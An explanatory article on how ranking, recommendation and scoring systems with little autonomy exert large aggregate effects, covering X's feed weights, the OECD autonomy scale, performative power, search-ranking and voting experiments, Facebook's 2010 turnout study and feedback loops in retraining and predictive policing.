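# Large aggregate influence from AI systems that make no autonomous decisions

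## Systems that rank, recommend or score but do not act

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user according to how it predicts that user will respond. On social media, the items are posts, and the resulting list is the user's feed. A feed might include a cousin's holiday photo, a report about a road closure and a stranger's argument about politics. The user can read the posts, reply to one or scroll past them all, and nothing further happens unless the user does something.

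Search engines order web pages in much the same way. Banks, courts and welfare agencies also use systems that give a person or a case a score or label. In all these cases, a person acts on the output. Engineers and policymakers often grade AI by its autonomy, meaning the degree to which a system can act without a person's involvement in the particular decision. A feed or a credit score ranks at or near the bottom of most such scales. Yet a large platform orders posts for millions of people, many times a day. Whether a system with no autonomy in any single decision can have large effects on a society depends on its aggregate influence, which is the total change it causes across everyone exposed to it, however small the change for each person.

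### How a recommender builds a feed

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that the big platforms' recommenders are far more alike than different. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code for its "For You" feed. Its May documentation (X, 2026) describes the feed's stages. X released the numbers the feed uses on 13 August, according to Antipov's report for a Russian technology site, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

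Platforms can't examine every post for every user while an app loads, so a fast, rough step first narrows the stock to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. X draws these from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by strangers. To search the strangers' posts, X uses one model to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each post, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words.

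A model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each remaining candidate, open the author's profile or watch the video, and how likely the user is to mute, block or report. The estimates are based mainly on what similar users did with similar posts. They are weak guesses about any one person. Narayanan notes that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much more accurate in aggregate.

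The system then combines the predictions into one score per post, as a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Unwelcome responses such as blocks and reports carry negative weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned reading of X's August code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a link. It explains that the formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will respond that way, and does not count likes or reports already received. A report had a weight of −234, but this did not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as many users concluded. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and would hardly affect the score without a large weight.

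The system mostly sorts posts by score, with some corrections. In the August code, a second post by the same author kept 62.5% of its score, and a stranger's post kept 75%. The system selected fifty posts, checked them a last time for spam, violence and the like, and showed the user up to 35.

Finally, the platform logs what the user does, and its engineers train later versions of the model on those logs. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole process as a loop from user to data to model and back to the user, in which the data partly reflect what the system displayed.

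A company's priorities enter most directly at the combining step, which the following example illustrates. It uses the three posts from the bus, with invented probabilities and the weight of a like fixed at 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, comment weight 1 | Score, comment weight 10 | Score, comment weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
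| Road closure | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Political argument | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.84 |

With equal weights, the photo ranks first and the argument last. The argument passes the road closure once the comment weight exceeds 2 and the photo once it exceeds 5.2. It therefore ranks first at a weight of 10, the ratio between the reply and like weights in X's August code. At 30, the original order is fully reversed. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in every case, and the order changes only because someone at the company has edited the comment weight.

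Companies change these weights. In 2018 Facebook gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like. It cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that platforms adjust their formulas frequently. X's August weights are already out of date. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's account of the code releases, Mick put the weight of a like at 0.708 by December and listed five successive values since August for the weight on "not interested", from −43.2 to −55.72.

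The weights serve an objective, the measurable quantity that a company builds or trains a system to increase. YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click until 2012 and has since ranked them by expected watch time. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, treats such objectives as central because what a feed displays depends heavily on what its designers chose to optimise and on the compromises they made. Published weights still leave much hidden. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, called X's code less transparent than it looks. Earlier versions openly contained measurements that distinguished Republican from Democratic posts, but a trained neural network now selects posts, and nobody can identify its biases from a list of weights.

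### Search rankings and scores

A search engine follows similar steps. The candidates are pages that match the query, and the system predicts how useful the searcher will find each one and returns an ordered list. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, classifies both search rankings and the recommendations of Netflix and Amazon as "personalisation" in its scheme for classifying AI. The important difference between search and a feed is how much freedom the operator has in choosing results. Search results are tied fairly closely to what the person typed, whereas a feed starts without a request, so the platform has almost complete control over what it recommends. A primer for judges from STRIPED (2026), a Harvard public-health programme, similarly distinguishes feeds built to hold attention from both search and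 chronological feeds, which list posts from followed accounts by date.

In search and feeds, the person who sees the output also acts on it, but scoring systems separate these roles. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) describes a credit-scoring system that uses a loan applicant's details, payment history and a set of rules to predict whether the applicant will repay. The system produces a prediction and a score but need not rank applicants. A bank employee reads the score, and the bank grants or refuses the loan. The employee may have no expertise in AI; the OECD lists the user's competence as "amateur". The applicant is affected by the decision but cannot opt out.

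Who can ignore the output depends on the system. A viewer who dislikes a recommended video can skip it. An applicant who thinks a credit score is mistaken cannot set it aside, because only the lender's employee can do that. Similarly, when a judge reads a risk score before a bail hearing, only the judge can disregard it, not the defendant.

### The OECD's levels of action autonomy

The OECD adapted its autonomy scale from one that researchers developed for aviation. The OECD scale has four levels, which differ in the part a person plays between the system's output and the resulting action.

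| Level | What the system can do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| No-action autonomy | Cannot act on its output | Uses or ignores the output at will |
| Low-action autonomy | Acts on its output after approval | Agrees or declines |
| Medium-action autonomy | Acts on its output by default | May veto |
| High-action autonomy | Acts on its output | Has no part in the decision |

A page of search results fits the lowest level well because only the user can decide whether to open a link or believe what the page contains. A recommended post also fits if it is treated as a suggestion to read something, as does a chat assistant's answer to a question.

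The OECD's experts classified credit scoring as "low autonomy", but the right grade depends on how the bank uses the score. If an employee reads the score and then writes a separate decision, the system has no-action autonomy. If the software releases the money when the employee presses "approve", it has low-action autonomy. If the software rejects every applicant below a cut-off without an employee reviewing the decision, it has high-action autonomy. The model and the scores could be identical in all three cases. An autonomy grade therefore describes how people and the system work together, which a bank can change without changing the model.

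People who tried to apply the framework also disagreed. The OECD invited volunteers to classify real systems, and 51 of them completed the questions for an online shop's recommendation engine and 26 for credit scoring. They could choose from three degrees of autonomy, and no more than half of them chose the same one for either system. The OECD attributed inconsistent answers mainly to overly general examples and a lack of technical information. For recommenders, answers probably also differed because it is unclear which act the question refers to.

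A feed selects posts and displays them without anyone approving the selection beforehand, so it has high-action autonomy if the act being judged is the display. It falls to the bottom of the scale only if the act being judged is the user's later click, purchase or vote. For a score, the later act is an official's ruling. Feeds and scores make no autonomous decisions in the sense that a user or official performs this final act, but that description leaves open how much the system has already determined by then.

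A ranking system may have a large influence on what users read, even though they can ignore any post it shows them, because they cannot read posts that never reach their screens. Instagram has said that users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds before it introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016. They missed them because there were more posts than they had time for, not because anyone had hidden them. In that situation, whatever determines the order of posts also determines, in practice, most of what people see.

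Users who can skip a post may still be unable to turn off the ranking that selected it. Australia has proposed a law that would require large platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer at Flinders University, doubted in eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) that many would do so. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, only one in five said they would turn such recommendations off if they could. The survey recorded intentions, so actual use could well be lower.

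### Autonomy, reach and effect

In its two-page summary of the framework, the OECD separates three things that discussions of AI risk easily conflate: how autonomous a system is in one decision, how many people it reaches, and how much it changes. The OECD asks separately how autonomous the system's actions are, whether its deployment is a pilot, narrow, broad or widespread, and what its outputs could do to people's rights and well-being. Across three of the OECD's worked examples, the answers vary independently of each other.

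| System | Autonomy | Deployment | Rights possibly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Low | Broad | Equality, property, economic and social rights |
| AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go | High | Narrow | None |
| GPT-3, a language model, used for creative writing | Low | Narrow | Freedom of thought, equality, the quality of democratic institutions |

The most autonomous of the three systems, a program that plays a board game against itself, affects almost nobody, while the credit-scoring system affects much of the population even though a bank employee makes the loan decision. A system's reach can also change without a change in its autonomy. The OECD could fairly call GPT-3's deployment narrow in 2022, but chat assistants built on later models are now widely used, and when they only answer questions they have the same place on the autonomy scale as GPT-3. These entries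 record what the OECD's experts thought possible rather than measurements, and the last column lists kinds of harm without estimating how often they occur.

The number of people a system reaches is, by itself, weak evidence of its effect. Millions of people may see an advertising banner and ignore it, while a risk score used by a single parole board may determine whether a prisoner spends the next five years in prison. Large audience figures for feeds and chat assistants therefore establish exposure, but showing influence requires further evidence.

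That evidence always comes from comparing what people do with a feed to what they would have done with an alternative, so the measured effect depends on the alternative. Researchers and legislators often choose the chronological feed, which seems the natural baseline. Narayanan objects that a chronological feed is also an algorithm, though a simple one, and that it too gives more reach to accounts that already have a lot of it. A platform could also compare its current ranking with a version that gives comments less weight, and find a much smaller difference than it would by comparing the current ranking with no ranking.

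## How small effects add up across a population

A weak influence on each person can change a population a great deal if it pushes everyone in the same direction. Much stronger influences can have little overall effect if, for example, a platform's ranking errors push some users one way and others the opposite way. Most of those effects cancel out, even when the platform reaches a billion people.

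Suppose a system makes a million decisions, each with an independent error that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each error has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent errors add, so the sum has a variance of one million. Its typical size is the square root of that, about 1,000 in either direction. If the chance of a +1 rises to 50.5%, the average error becomes 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01, and the million errors sum to about 10,000.

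| Decisions | Typical sum of independent errors | Sum of a shared bias of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The independent errors grow with the square root of the number of decisions, while the shared bias grows in direct proportion. Below 10,000 decisions, the bias is smaller than the noise from those errors, so neither a user looking at their own feed nor a researcher with a few hundred volunteers could detect it. At 100 million decisions, the bias is 100 times larger than the noise.

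Software can easily cause many errors in the same direction. A thousand newspaper editors have different prejudices, which partly offset one another, but when a platform raises the weight of a comment in its ranking formula, every user's feed tilts towards posts that provoke comments. Lenders or employers that rely on the same scoring model likewise share its errors. Even when errors cancel out in the total, an applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses gains nothing when the bank wrongly accepts someone else.

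### Performative power

A net total therefore misses part of what a firm can do to people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure that counts each person's change whichever way it goes. They define a firm's performative power, P, as

P = sup over f ∈ F of (1/|U|) × Σ over u ∈ U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

| Symbol | Meaning | Example for a video platform |
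|---|---|---|
| U, \|U\| | The population, and the number of people in it | All viewers |
| u | One person in the population | One viewer |
| F | The set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm | All the ranking formulas it could use |
| f | One of those changes | A lower weight on comments |
| z(u) | The person's data as things stand | Minutes of political video watched per day |
| z_f(u) | The same person's data if the firm made change f | Minutes watched under the new formula |
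| dist | A measure of the distance between the two | The difference in minutes, ignoring its sign |
| E | The expected value, needed because behaviour is partly random | The average over many possible days |
| Σ | The sum over everyone in the population | The changes of all viewers, added up |
| sup | The supremum, which is the largest average change that any f in F can cause or approach | The result of the most disruptive formula |

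A toy platform has four viewers and only two possible changes. It can lower the weight of comments for everyone or give each viewer a different mix of videos. The table shows how many minutes of political video each viewer would watch, ignoring randomness.

| Viewer | Now | Lower comment weight | Size of change | Different mix for each viewer | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
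| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 34 | 6 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 25 | 22 | 3 | 25 | 10 |

The platform's performative power is the larger of the two average changes, 10 minutes a day. Yet the change that produces it doesn't affect total viewing, because two viewers watch more and two watch less by offsetting amounts. The weaker change cuts average viewing by 3 minutes. The 10-minute figure is more relevant to concerns about individual viewers. Someone worried about an election would usually look at the 3-minute figure, since only a net movement of votes alters the result.

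P is an average, so it does not grow with the number of users, and a small platform could have as much performative power as a large one. The total change is P multiplied by the population. With 50 million viewers like these four, the second change would alter 500 million minutes of viewing a day.

The supremum covers everything the firm could do, including things it never does, so an outsider who tests a single change learns only a lower bound on P. The investigator must also choose which people, data and changes to consider, and a poor choice can make P meaningless. Hardt and colleagues add that power is different from harm. A change that replaced rumours with accurate news would count as much as the reverse.

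"Performative Power" analyses a simplified market to find out what raises or lowers a firm's performative power, which is its ability to change people's behaviour through its algorithm. People in this market adapt to the firm's rule whenever the benefit outweighs the effort. Video makers, for instance, might lengthen their videos if the platform promotes long ones. The most effort a maker will put in is equal to the value of promotion minus the value of the best alternative elsewhere. If the alternative is just as good, the maker will put in no effort, and even a monopoly has no performative power.

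In a simple example, three makers' videos last 2, 6 and 9 minutes, and each maker would add up to 3 minutes in return for promotion. If the platform promotes every video of at least 9 minutes, the second maker adds 3 minutes. The third already qualifies, and the first changes nothing because qualifying would take 7 extra minutes. The average change is 1 minute, and no other single threshold produces a larger one. With a separate threshold for each maker, the platform can require 5, 9 and 12 minutes, and all three add 3. Personalisation raises performative power in the model because the firm can push each person to their own limit.

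Competition lowers P. In the model, two firms offer identical services and people join whichever asks less of them, so each firm lowers its demands until any further cut would lose it money. If one firm then raised its demands, its users would move to the rival and carry on as before. Neither firm can profitably change anyone's behaviour, so P is zero for both. This result requires only two competitors, but their services must be perfect substitutes and people must be able to switch freely between them. Those conditions don't hold for someone whose friends all post on one social network.

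### Moving a search result down the page

Performative power is easy to measure in search because a researcher can change the order of the results and count the clicks. Hardt and colleagues started from an existing estimate for search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who found that moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, about 21% of the second slot's click rate. That figure is a lower bound on performative power only if the adverts one person sees don't affect what other people click.

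In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on ordinary search results without Google's help. They built a Chrome extension that hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. Some pages stayed as Google had made them. On others, the extension swapped the first result with the second or third, or hid adverts and shopping boxes, but it never added anything. It recorded the position of each click, but not the search terms or the sites people visited.

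The researchers recruited 85 people through personal contact and email, and collected 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. They discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when participants might have been on their best behaviour, and from pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results, which left 45,625.

Moving Google's top result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%, a loss of about 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. Whichever result was first drew the most clicks on average, but relevance still mattered. Google's own first choice drew more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when the extension put it there. The largest effect, a 66% loss of the top result's clicks, came from combining a demotion with adverts and shopping boxes. That estimate is less secure because only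 3.2% of the clicks came from pages where Google would have shown a shopping box.

The researchers chose these arrangements with a 2017 case in mind, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites and displaying its own service prominently. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. To estimate the effect on such a rival, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that 80% of its visitors come from Google and that 70% of those arrive while it ranks in the top two. Using their figure of a 53% average loss of clicks after a demotion, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

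*Market or Markets?* (2024) describes a natural experiment in which Edelman and Lai used accidental differences in wording that determined whether a search brought up Google's flight service. When the service appeared, unpaid clicks to travel agencies fell by 55% and paid clicks rose by 65%. The same page design steered all these searchers in the same direction, from free links towards ones that advertisers pay for.

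The browser experiment provides limited support for larger claims. Its participants were a convenience sample, and its Bing results rest on only about 600 searches. It also made small changes that users did not seem to notice. In the Commission's investigation, an earlier experiment on Bing ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality, so a search engine that rearranged its pages too much would probably lose users. The experiment also measured clicks, and people who open a different page have not necessarily changed their minds.

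### Search rankings and voting preferences

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson reported five experiments, involving 4,556 undecided voters, on whether the order of search results can change how people intend to vote. Epstein (2023) reprints the study in *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to the US Senate.

In the first four experiments, Americans read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said which they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine that gave everyone the same 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages favourable to Gillard first, another saw those favourable to Abbott first, and a third saw them in a balanced order. Afterwards the subjects stated their preference again.

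Epstein and Robertson's main measure, "vote manipulation power", is the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the candidate their ranking favoured. In the largest American experiment, with 2,100 people, that number rose from 701 to 961 across the two biased groups, an increase of 37.1%. These groups contained 1,400 people, so the net gain of 260 was 18.6 percentage points. Interpreting 37.1% as the share of voters who changed sides would therefore overstate the effect by a factor of about two.

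The effect is still large, and hardly anyone spotted the cause. In one version, the researchers hid the bias by placing a single page for the other candidate third on the list, and no subjects in that first trial showed any awareness of the bias.

One objection is that these subjects had almost no other information about the candidates. In the largest American experiment, they rated their familiarity with the two Australian candidates at 1.9 out of 10 on average. Apart from short biographies, their only source was the mock search engine, which they used for about five minutes on average. Real voters have usually been hearing about the candidates for months from rival campaigns, television and friends. The researchers raised this problem themselves, and found an effect of 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more.

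They therefore ran the fifth experiment during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 undecided voters who knew the three main candidates well. The effect fell to 10.6%. The study's abstract says that biased rankings can shift preferences "by 20% or more", but the Indian result reaches 19.8% only if the researchers remove the 2.6% of subjects whose responses went against the bias. Zweig's *Watching the watchers* points out that Epstein has also said publicly that rankings can shift as many as 80% of voters in some groups. The study reports a figure of 80% for moderate Republicans judging the Australian candidates, one of many overlapping groups that the researchers describe as somewhat arbitrary.

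Later experiments have reproduced the basic result under similar conditions. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, found a shift of 39.0% in a series of experiments with 3,600 people from 39 countries. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tested opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality instead of elections, and found shifts of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively among 1,137 Americans. They excluded people with strong views on the topic, and recruited the subjects for at least the first two experiments in 2016. Repetition may strengthen the effect, since *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports larger shifts after several exposures to content with the same slant.

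These replications make it hard to dismiss the laboratory effect as a fluke. They are a weaker answer to the objection, because they also used a mock search engine or people without firm opinions, and Epstein was an author of both the 2018 and 2024 studies.

Estimating the effect on an election from such a result takes several more steps. If, for illustration, 10% of voters are undecided, half of them look the candidates up online, and a biased ranking moves a net 5% of those who do, the favoured candidate gains 0.25% of the electorate. A large shift in the laboratory could therefore become a small one at the polls. A gain of that size can still decide a close race, but it would require the search engine to favour the same candidate throughout, and the experiments did not test whether any real search engine does so.

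### Facebook's voting message in 2010

The best-known measurement of a tiny effect on real votes comes from an experiment Facebook ran on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. It included every adult American who opened the site that day, about 61 million people. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the results.

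Some 60 million Facebook users saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had pressed the button, and the faces of up to six friends who had pressed it. About 611,000 users saw the same message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. Facebook did not need a recommender for this, since it was urging everyone to do the same thing.

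The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message, or roughly one extra voter for every 256 people. The message without faces made no difference. A study of ordinary size would be far too small to detect a 0.39-point effect. Bond and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier research concluded that online appeals to vote do not work.

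Multiplying 0.39% by 60 million users gives about 234,000 votes, but the researchers claimed only 60,000 from the direct effect. They counted only users whom they could match to a voting record and assumed no effect on anyone else. The 6.3 million matched users came from states with about 40% of registered voters, so the calculation is roughly 0.0039 × 6.3 million ÷ 0.40. Assuming no effect on unmatched users is cautious, but the multiplication also magnifies the statistical uncertainty. With a standard error of 0.17 points, the estimate is consistent with anything from about 9,000 to 114,000 direct votes.

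Bond and colleagues estimated that 280,000 of the 340,000 extra votes usually quoted came from people who voted because a close friend had received the message. They compared the friends of users who saw the message with the friends of users who did not. Each close friend who saw it raised a person's chance of voting by an estimated 0.224 percentage points. When the researchers reshuffled the data to see what chance alone would produce, 95% of the results lay between −0.181 and 0.174, so the estimate is slightly above that range. The estimate also depends on their definition of a close friend as someone in the top fifth for frequency of contact, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting.

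If the estimate is right, a firm's influence can extend well beyond the people who see its output, and a simple sum over users would miss part of it. Hardt and colleagues had to assume that one viewer's display does not affect another viewer's behaviour, but in the Facebook case most of the estimated effect came from people influencing each other.

The extra votes amounted to 0.14% of the voting-age population. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But the 2010 message encouraged voting without favouring a party, and a message that goes to everyone adds voters on both sides. To change a result, a company would have to send such a message selectively. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has warned that Facebook could do this by prompting only one candidate's supporters.

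*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes how Facebook and the researchers repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. The effect on turnout was 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.44. It was distinguishable from zero only after the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010. The effect per person appeared smaller than in the first experiment, but Facebook had grown since then, so the estimated number of direct votes rose to 90,000. Friends accounted for another 180,000, or two-thirds of the total.

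The second experiment also tested the banner at the top of the page separately from stories in the feed about friends who had voted. Neither had a clear effect on turnout by itself. The banner's effect seemed to spread to close friends, while the estimated spread from the feed stories was close to zero, perhaps because they competed with many other posts about the election. The stories also lacked the banner's voting button and polling-place link. Both experiments added a message without changing the ranking of other posts, whereas later experiments on live feeds changed the ranking.

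## How predictions change the data they learn from

Unlike Facebook's one-time voting message, a recommender that trains on its own users' logs is part of a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. For example, if a video gets extra views because it was ranked high, those views later count as evidence that people like it. Depending on how people respond, a small initial influence can grow with each new version of the recommender, level off or fade.

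### Where retraining settles

Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes people will spend on a video and gives videos with higher predictions a more prominent place. With a prediction of zero, people would watch for 10 minutes, and each extra minute in the prediction adds half a minute of viewing:

outcome = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

The platform first predicts 0 minutes and observes 10. It retrains the model, which now predicts 10, and observes 15. The next two versions predict 15 and 17.5. The table shows the results for this and other strengths of feedback.

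| Minutes of viewing per predicted minute | Successive predictions | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| −1 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates forever |
| +1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Grows without limit |

With feedback of +0.5, a prediction of 20 produces an outcome of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Any other prediction gets half as far from 20 with each round of retraining. Feedback is negative when people react against a forecast, as when a map service predicts a quiet road and drivers crowd onto it. At −0.5, the predictions alternate above and below about 6.7, getting closer to it each time.

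If a model predicts that people will watch for 20 minutes and they do, it looks perfectly accurate. But they would have watched for only 10 minutes if the prediction had been zero, so the prediction caused half of the viewing. The model that settles at 6.7 minutes looks just as accurate, although it has cut viewing by a third. The platform can't detect either effect by comparing predictions with outcomes, because every prediction influenced the outcome before the platform recorded it.

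In 1928, long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that some forecast will come true even after publication, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and both stay within the same bounds. Their proof does not guarantee that a forecaster will find that forecast by trial and error. If the outcome is always 10 minus the forecast, for example, a forecast of 5 would come true, but a model that starts at 0 and retrains on each outcome would alternate between 10 and 0.

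Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when retraining does get there. Performative prediction is their name for prediction that changes the outcome it forecasts. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone deploys that model. Retraining then follows the rule

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ(current))

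where the loss is a measure of prediction error. A model is performatively stable if this rule returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in the video example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | Sensitivity | The most that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit | 0.5 |
| γ | Strong convexity | A minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best parameters | 2 |
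| β | Smoothness | The most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit | 2 |

In words, the model's effect on the data must be weak compared with how firmly any given data set determines the best model. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If the platform uses squared error as its loss, γ and β both equal 2, so the multiplier is 0.5, as in the table. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so there is no stable point and the model's predictions alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

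Even when retraining settles on a model, another model may have a smaller error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5). Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The error is lower because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

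Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review with the same main title, call this second route to low error "steering", as opposed to learning. A firm can learn what people are going to do, or it can push them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. How far it can push them depends on its performative power. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimise for steering, because each round treats the latest data as given. It can still change people's behaviour a lot, as when viewing rose from 10 minutes to 20.

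The theorem covers only weak influence, and a large platform's influence may be strong. Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can work under strong influence too. He splits each outcome into a stable signal, such as a video's quality, and a part that the prediction causes. He adds a penalty that shrinks every prediction. With feedback of +1.2, a penalty that halves each new prediction turns the runaway sequence into 0, 5, 8, 9.8 and so on, settling at 12.5. A video with half the stable signal settles at 6.25. Both predictions are far too low, since people watch the first video for 25 minutes, but they rank the two videos correctly. Hardt concludes that even if display rank accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality.

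That conclusion depends on every item receiving equally strong feedback. When the strength varies, Hardt's formula allows the worse video to win. Without a penalty, a video with a stable signal of 10 and feedback of 0.2 settles at 12.5 minutes, while one with a signal of 8 and feedback of 0.5 settles at 16. A prominent place probably does help some videos, such as short clips with striking thumbnails, more than others. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) offers a different remedy, reporting that a system can always reach stability efficiently if it may mix several models at random.

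### Five kinds of loop

The mathematics of performative prediction does not specify how a model changes the data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so it collects even less of their speech |
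| Individual | The person | Recommended articles shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

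Several of these loops can operate at once, and a lender's decisions could involve all five. People may also respond strategically, for instance by opening extra credit lines to look more creditworthy. Pagan and colleagues call this an adversarial loop.

The distinctions matter because different loops can produce similar data. If someone clicks on more and more football videos, the recommender may have changed what that person wants, which is an individual loop. It may also have raised clicks just by putting football at the top, which is an outcome loop, and the person may be no more interested in football than before.

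Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop in a recommender with 1,000 users, who belonged to two groups with different levels of interest in one item. In the sampling simulation, users left if the system did not recommend the item to them, and their replacements were more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, although the system did not use group membership. This result depends heavily on the assumption that newcomers resemble existing users, and a platform that recruited evenly from both groups would probably keep a more balanced audience.

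### Patrols and crime records

When a model's predictions affect the data it later learns from, the records can diverge from the facts even if the facts never change. Predictive policing is the standard example. Software such as PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used in the 2010s, uses records of past incidents to forecast where crime will occur. Officers go to those places and record what they find, and the new records become data for the next forecast. Crime on streets that nobody patrols enters the records only if a resident reports it.

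*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces predictive policing to a model with one officer and two districts. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random with probability proportional to its recorded incidents. If the officer finds a crime there, that district's record grows by one. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so a district with two-thirds of the crime should get two-thirds of the visits.

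Suppose the officer finds a crime on 30% of visits to district A and 60% of visits to district B. The correct share of patrols for B is then 67%. Each district starts with 10 records, and the software updates the odds every 100 days. In the first round, the officer makes 50 visits to each district and finds 15 crimes in A and 30 in B. The table continues the calculation, using average numbers of crimes instead of random ones.

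| After round | Records for A | Records for B | B's share of the next patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 62% |
| 2 | 37 | 77 | 68% |
| 3 | 46 | 118 | 72% |
| 4 | 55 | 161 | 75% |

B's share of patrols passes the correct figure in the second round and keeps rising, and in the long run B gets every patrol. B has more records partly because it has more crime and partly because it gets more visits, but the software attributes the whole difference to crime.

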